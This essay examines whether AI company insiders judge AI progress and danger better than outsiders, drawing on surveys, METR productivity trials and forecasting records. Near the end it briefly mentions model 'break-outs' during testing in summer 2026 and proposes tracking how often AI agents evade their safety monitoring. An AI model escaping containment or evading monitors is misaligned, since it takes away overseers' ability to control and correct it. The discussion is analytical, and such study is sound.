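Selection explains a steady gap better than it explains a recent change. The employees Mills described had given up an earlier belief, and Chan had repeatedly revised her predictions. Hiring can't explain why someone already at a company changed their mind, but it could explain a change in the average, because a fast-growing company might have hired many worried people in a single year. Researchers could separate the effect of hiring from changes of mind by surveying new employees before their first day and again a year later, alongside applicants who received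 an offer but took a job elsewhere.

### Commercial motives

AI companies' warnings may be partly advertising, because describing a technology as dangerously powerful can also make it sound valuable. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, said the company helped shape the wording of the July statement. The Next Web describes OpenAI and Anthropic as warning about risks while releasing bigger models and preparing to go public.

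Companies also have a financial reason to play down the danger. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) explains that in the months before they planned to sell shares, OpenAI and Anthropic had to convince investors that their businesses were sound and governments that their models were acceptably safe. A report that employees think the best models are too dangerous to release doesn't help with either. Employees who own shares would also lose money if their company stopped training new models.

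Motives explain official statements better than they explain private fear. Some employees in Mills' article were afraid that executives would put profit before safety, which a company would be unlikely to use as marketing. An executive's speech about the risks, whether alarming or reassuring, is weaker evidence of how near the danger feels than such private fears are.

### Climate scientists and nuclear workers

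Climate scientists also worry more than the public about warming. Weber gives three reasons: they have more information, and more reliable information, they see some of the effects for themselves, and they are trained to trust statistics and models. Weber considers the training perhaps the most important.

Direct experience and better information could both help explain the alarm among AI insiders, who work with the strongest models and have access to confidential data. Training is a less convincing explanation, because the academics in Field's survey could read a graph of AI progress as well as anyone at OpenAI, and many were not very worried. Weber offered these reasons to explain an observed difference but did not test them separately, so we don't know how much each one contributes, even for climate scientists.

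Nuclear power shows that close contact can have the opposite effect. Work by the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg and others has often found that experts and nuclear plant workers see less risk than outsiders do. Parkhill and colleagues found that some people who live near a plant grow used to it. Like people inside AI companies, nuclear workers have direct experience and better information than the public, so these don't always make a danger feel nearer.

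Working with AI probably reassures people less than working with nuclear reactors does. A reactor operator sees the same design run safely day after day, and each safe shift is evidence about the next. An AI company replaces its best model every few months, so a safe year with one model is less reassuring about its successor. Nuclear engineers also understand how a reactor works and can explain what will shut it down, whereas Fortune cites a claim that AI researchers only have "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

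Fear may also have opposite effects on who works in nuclear power and who works in AI. People who are afraid of radiation tend not to apply for jobs at nuclear plants, but someone who is afraid of advanced AI may join an AI company to help make the technology safer, or because they think other companies would be less careful. A survey of nuclear workers would therefore leave out many of the most frightened people, while a survey of AI safety teams would include many of them.

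People who use a chatbot every day are like the neighbors of a nuclear plant in that they live with the technology without seeing inside it, and most days are uneventful. That may be why AI can come to seem ordinary to them, while it seems dangerous to the people who work on it every day.

### Insiders who are less alarmed

Many insiders don't share the alarm, even among those who signed the July statement. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were most likely but the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. Dawn Song, a research executive at Meta, called deliberate pacing a potentially extreme measure that the world might never need. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, didn't want the United States to slow down while its competitors kept going. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, goes much further and considers the chance of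 an AI catastrophe effectively zero, according to Field.

Alarmed and unalarmed insiders can agree about today's models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Hubinger likewise judged current models low-risk but estimated a high risk over the next decade.

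People inside AI companies disagree mostly about what happens next. Someone who expects AI research to keep accelerating and methods of control to fall behind will feel that the danger is close. A colleague may expect the acceleration to run into obstacles, or safety research to speed up too. Inside information doesn't settle the matter. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers from both organizations were very unsure how to interpret it.

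## Does closer contact with AI make people's judgements more accurate?

Closer contact with AI makes people better at judging some things, such as which of its answers to trust on familiar tasks, but it can leave them badly wrong about others. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers who used AI in their own projects believed that it had saved them time, when it had slowed them down.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

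In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 programmers to complete 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large open-source projects. The programmers had worked on these projects for five years on average. They chose the tasks themselves and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Claude models from early 2025 in a code editor called Cursor.

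The table applies the average results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 |
| Programmers' prediction beforehand | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Using AI reduced the programmers' error only slightly, from 43 minutes to 39. The machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, were even further off, although the researchers had offered to pay them for accuracy.

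The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest. They also knew that AI made mistakes, and accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. But someone who finishes a task with AI in two hours never finds out how long it would have taken without AI. Screen recordings suggest why the work may have felt quick. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it giving the AI instructions, waiting for it and checking what it produced. Some said this took less effort, and people can easily mistake less effort for less time.

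Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI slows programmers down in every setting. The programmers they studied knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. AI might have helped a newcomer to a small project a lot.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved, because some programmers refused to take part when they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

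METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, though its data can't show by how much. A programmer who felt faster with AI in both 2025 and 2026 would therefore have been wrong the first year and probably right the second.

People may overestimate how much AI helps them, even when it does help. The technical workers who told METR that AI had doubled the value of their work typically thought it had tripled their speed. The two figures differ partly because AI makes it easy to do things that hardly matter, such as building an interactive dashboard when a plain table would have been enough. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of only two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

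Users may also overlook problems that their use of AI creates for other people. A programmer who writes twice as much code notices the increase, but may not notice the extra time a colleague spends checking it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data on 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers were still getting more done, but code review time and the numbers of bugs and incidents had all grown several times faster than those gains.

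People inside AI companies could be making the same mistakes. Anthropic's staff have informally reported that internal models speed up their work about 12-fold. Cotra compared this with METR's estimate that the company's models were improving twice as fast as before. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power. If computing power is growing no faster than before, progress on methods must have sped up by more than the overall rate, and Cotra puts this at two to three times. Cotra also assumes that researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that speeding up progress on methods by a factor of *s* takes

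*s*² times as much labor,

or between 4 and 9 times as much. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about 10.

That is close to what the staff say. But the same steps, starting from METR's lower estimate of the acceleration (1.4), give a factor of about three before the final adjustment. The staff may therefore be roughly right, or they may be overstating their gains several times over.

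### Who predicted the mathematics?

Dated forecasts are a better test of judgement than feelings about speed, because people can eventually check them. In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%. For 2030, the median was about 20%.

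AI had helped to solve two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by November 2026. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), it ran to 17 million lines, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checking programs had accepted it.

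The experts' forecasts for 2030 look too low, but events with a one-in-five chance do sometimes happen. The rules for resolving the question may also have lowered the forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication, so the question will stay formally open until late 2028 at the earliest.

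That delay matters much less for the 2040 forecasts. Forecasters often score a prediction by the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. If the institute accepts either solution, the scores will be

- (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 for an expert who gave 30%,
- (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 for one who gave 60%,
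- (0.81 − 1)² ≈ 0.04 for one who gave 81%.

Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, so the most doubtful quarter of the panel will have done worse than that. But you can't tell from one question who is a good forecaster, because a person who believes every bold claim about AI would also have scored well on it.

Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster who also works on the panel, gave a 40% chance for 2030, about twice the median, mainly because of a remark by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. At the beginning of 2025, Hassabis suggested that the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize Problem, and press reports later named Navier–Stokes as the likely one. A different company solved it, a few months after the date Hassabis had implied. Mayland could make this forecast without using DeepMind's systems, by judging whether someone who did use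 them was credible.

Other outsiders expected a longer wait. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), 17 people gave a median date of December 2035 for a stricter question, which requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Terence Tao's estimate of about 2050 shows that deep knowledge of mathematics was not enough for an accurate forecast either.

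Recent experience with the right system could mislead people too. In August 2026, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it had made significant progress on a related problem. By November, anyone who judged AI's abilities by that failure was out of date.

### Insiders, experts and the public on timing

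Hassabis's forecast was only slightly off, but that doesn't show that insiders are reliable in general. Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, who both run AI companies, predicted faster progress than occurred. The table compares these forecasts with others whose dates have passed or whose outcomes are now fairly clear.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Predicted timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2024 | Increasingly likely that AI will surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025 | AI still couldn't do many ordinary jobs | Too early |
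| Hassabis, early 2025 | DeepMind might solve a Millennium Prize Problem in about 18 months | OpenAI solved one in September 2026 | About right |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | AI wrote 75% of new code at Google in 2026 | Too early |
| Median LEAP expert, summer 2025 | 20% chance that AI helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | AI helped to solve two by November 2026 | Probably too late |
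| Median LEAP expert, spring 2026 | By the end of 2026, AI will manage software tasks of 3.4 hours | It managed 3.1 hours by May 8 | Almost certainly too late |
| American public, before ChatGPT | 50% chance by 2026 that machines can do almost all economically relevant work | Machines still can't do much of the physical work | Probably too early |

The Google figure comes from *Vibe Coding*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the 3.4-hour forecast, which refers to the longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and a new Anthropic model doubled it before the survey closed.

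The panel's experts were too cautious about other short-term progress as well. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that test results in late 2025 had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. The experts have kept their long-range forecasts long, and these may still prove right, since early gains could run into obstacles. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that human-level AI existed, and expected this to happen in 2050 if it happened at all. The question covers only work that is mainly non-physical, so slow progress in robotics can't explain the late date.

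Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of AI industry staff, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. But the industry group includes many people who have never used an unreleased model, so the comparison can't show whether people at the leading companies forecast better.

All these records are short. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that too few forecasts have reached their target dates to show which forecasters deserve trust. The table also over-represents famous forecasts, and company leaders make many forecasts. At most, the table shows that insiders have sometimes seen a breakthrough coming sooner than outsiders did, and have sometimes announced one that didn't arrive on time.

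### A good record on timing is not a record on danger

People who correctly predict the pace of AI progress may still be wrong about its consequences. Epoch AI, a research group, checked predictions for 2025 by a group of mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. That is a reason to take their next forecasts of test scores seriously, but predicting extinction requires a view on whether people can control systems that nobody has built yet, rather than just a sense of the trend in scores.

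Forecasts of catastrophe are also very hard to score. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years and another gives 1%. The first person then expects a safe decade with 90% probability and the second with 99%, so a safe decade would favor the second forecast by only 1.1 to 1. If a catastrophe did happen, there might be no survivors to compare the forecasts.

Forecasters could build a track record on smaller events that might come before a loss of control, for example by predicting how often AI agents evade their safety monitoring. That would at least test whether people who worry about losing control are good at predicting its early signs.

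### The case that AI is a normal technology

People who use AI every day and see little change around them may know something insiders overlook. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed life over decades while people stayed in control of them.

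The argument depends on the difference between capability and adoption. A company can release a better model in an afternoon, but a hospital then has to test it, train its staff and settle who is liable for the model's mistakes. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors, because their owners first had to rearrange buildings and production lines designed around a central steam engine.

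Figures on the use of AI at work are consistent with this. Murphy and colleagues estimate that about 4% of American work hours involved generative AI in November 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out. Self-driving cars provided only 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because companies have to win over cities and regulators one at a time. Similarly, the backlog of code reviews is growing because AI has sped up writing code more than checking it.

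The same gap may be why AI researchers expected the automation of every occupation to come much later than machines that outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also depends on businesses deploying the technology. The accountant who uses AI only to soften his emails may therefore be right that his office will change slowly, even if he underrates what the best models can do.

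Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to danger. They argue that a system's power matters more than its intelligence, and that people can limit its power with familiar measures such as audits, fail-safes and restrictions on access. If so, slow adoption gives institutions time to notice problems and fix them.

Critics, including the AI Futures Project, which wrote the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, reply that AI companies don't have to wait for hospitals to adopt AI. They can use a new model in their own research as soon as it is ready, and that may be the only adoption needed to reach much more powerful AI. METR's findings at Anthropic have since strengthened this reply. Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and according to Mowshowitz, the measured speed-up put Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027*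 schedule. If the critics are right, advanced AI could arrive while most offices still look much as they did in 2024, giving the people who work there little warning.

Slow adoption also gives less protection if AI can do harm before anyone adopts it. The break-outs of summer 2026, for example, happened while developers were still testing the models. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better containment is the kind of ordinary safeguard they recommend. They could add that messier work, which METR's evidence mostly doesn't cover, may slow AI research.

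Narayanan and Kapoor later clarified that "normal" did not mean unimportant, and in November 2025 they published a joint statement with *AI 2027* authors. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until a much stronger, human-level form of it existed, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. The dispute is therefore partly about when such a system will arrive, and an office worker who sees slow change today has little evidence about that.

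### What each kind of contact can show

Daily use gives people good evidence of how reliable AI is now on tasks they know well. An accountant who has checked a chatbot's figures against the ledger every week for a year knows a lot about how reliable its bookkeeping is. She knows much less about its legal advice, because people generalize poorly from one task to another. She may also misjudge how much time it saves her, as the programmers in METR's study did. To find out, she could list some similar jobs, toss a coin to decide which ones to do with AI, and time them all.

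Using frontier models gives better evidence of how fast AI is improving, especially if the user gives every new model the same hard tasks and records the results, because it is easy to forget what the previous model couldn't do. Insiders have an advantage here, but outsiders can get some of it by paying for the best public models or reading careful measurements like METR's. Neither group can tell from past improvement alone whether it will continue or how soon it will change ordinary workplaces.

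Neither kind of use is good evidence by itself about the chance of a catastrophe. That chance depends on whether developers can control systems stronger than today's, how much power people give those systems, and how well institutions respond when something goes wrong. A year of safe use is weak evidence about any of this unless dangerous systems would have caused trouble early, as the calculation with Bayes' rule showed. Rapid progress may leave less time to prepare, but it doesn't show that control will fail. METR still judged the risk from Anthropic's mid-2026 models to be low.
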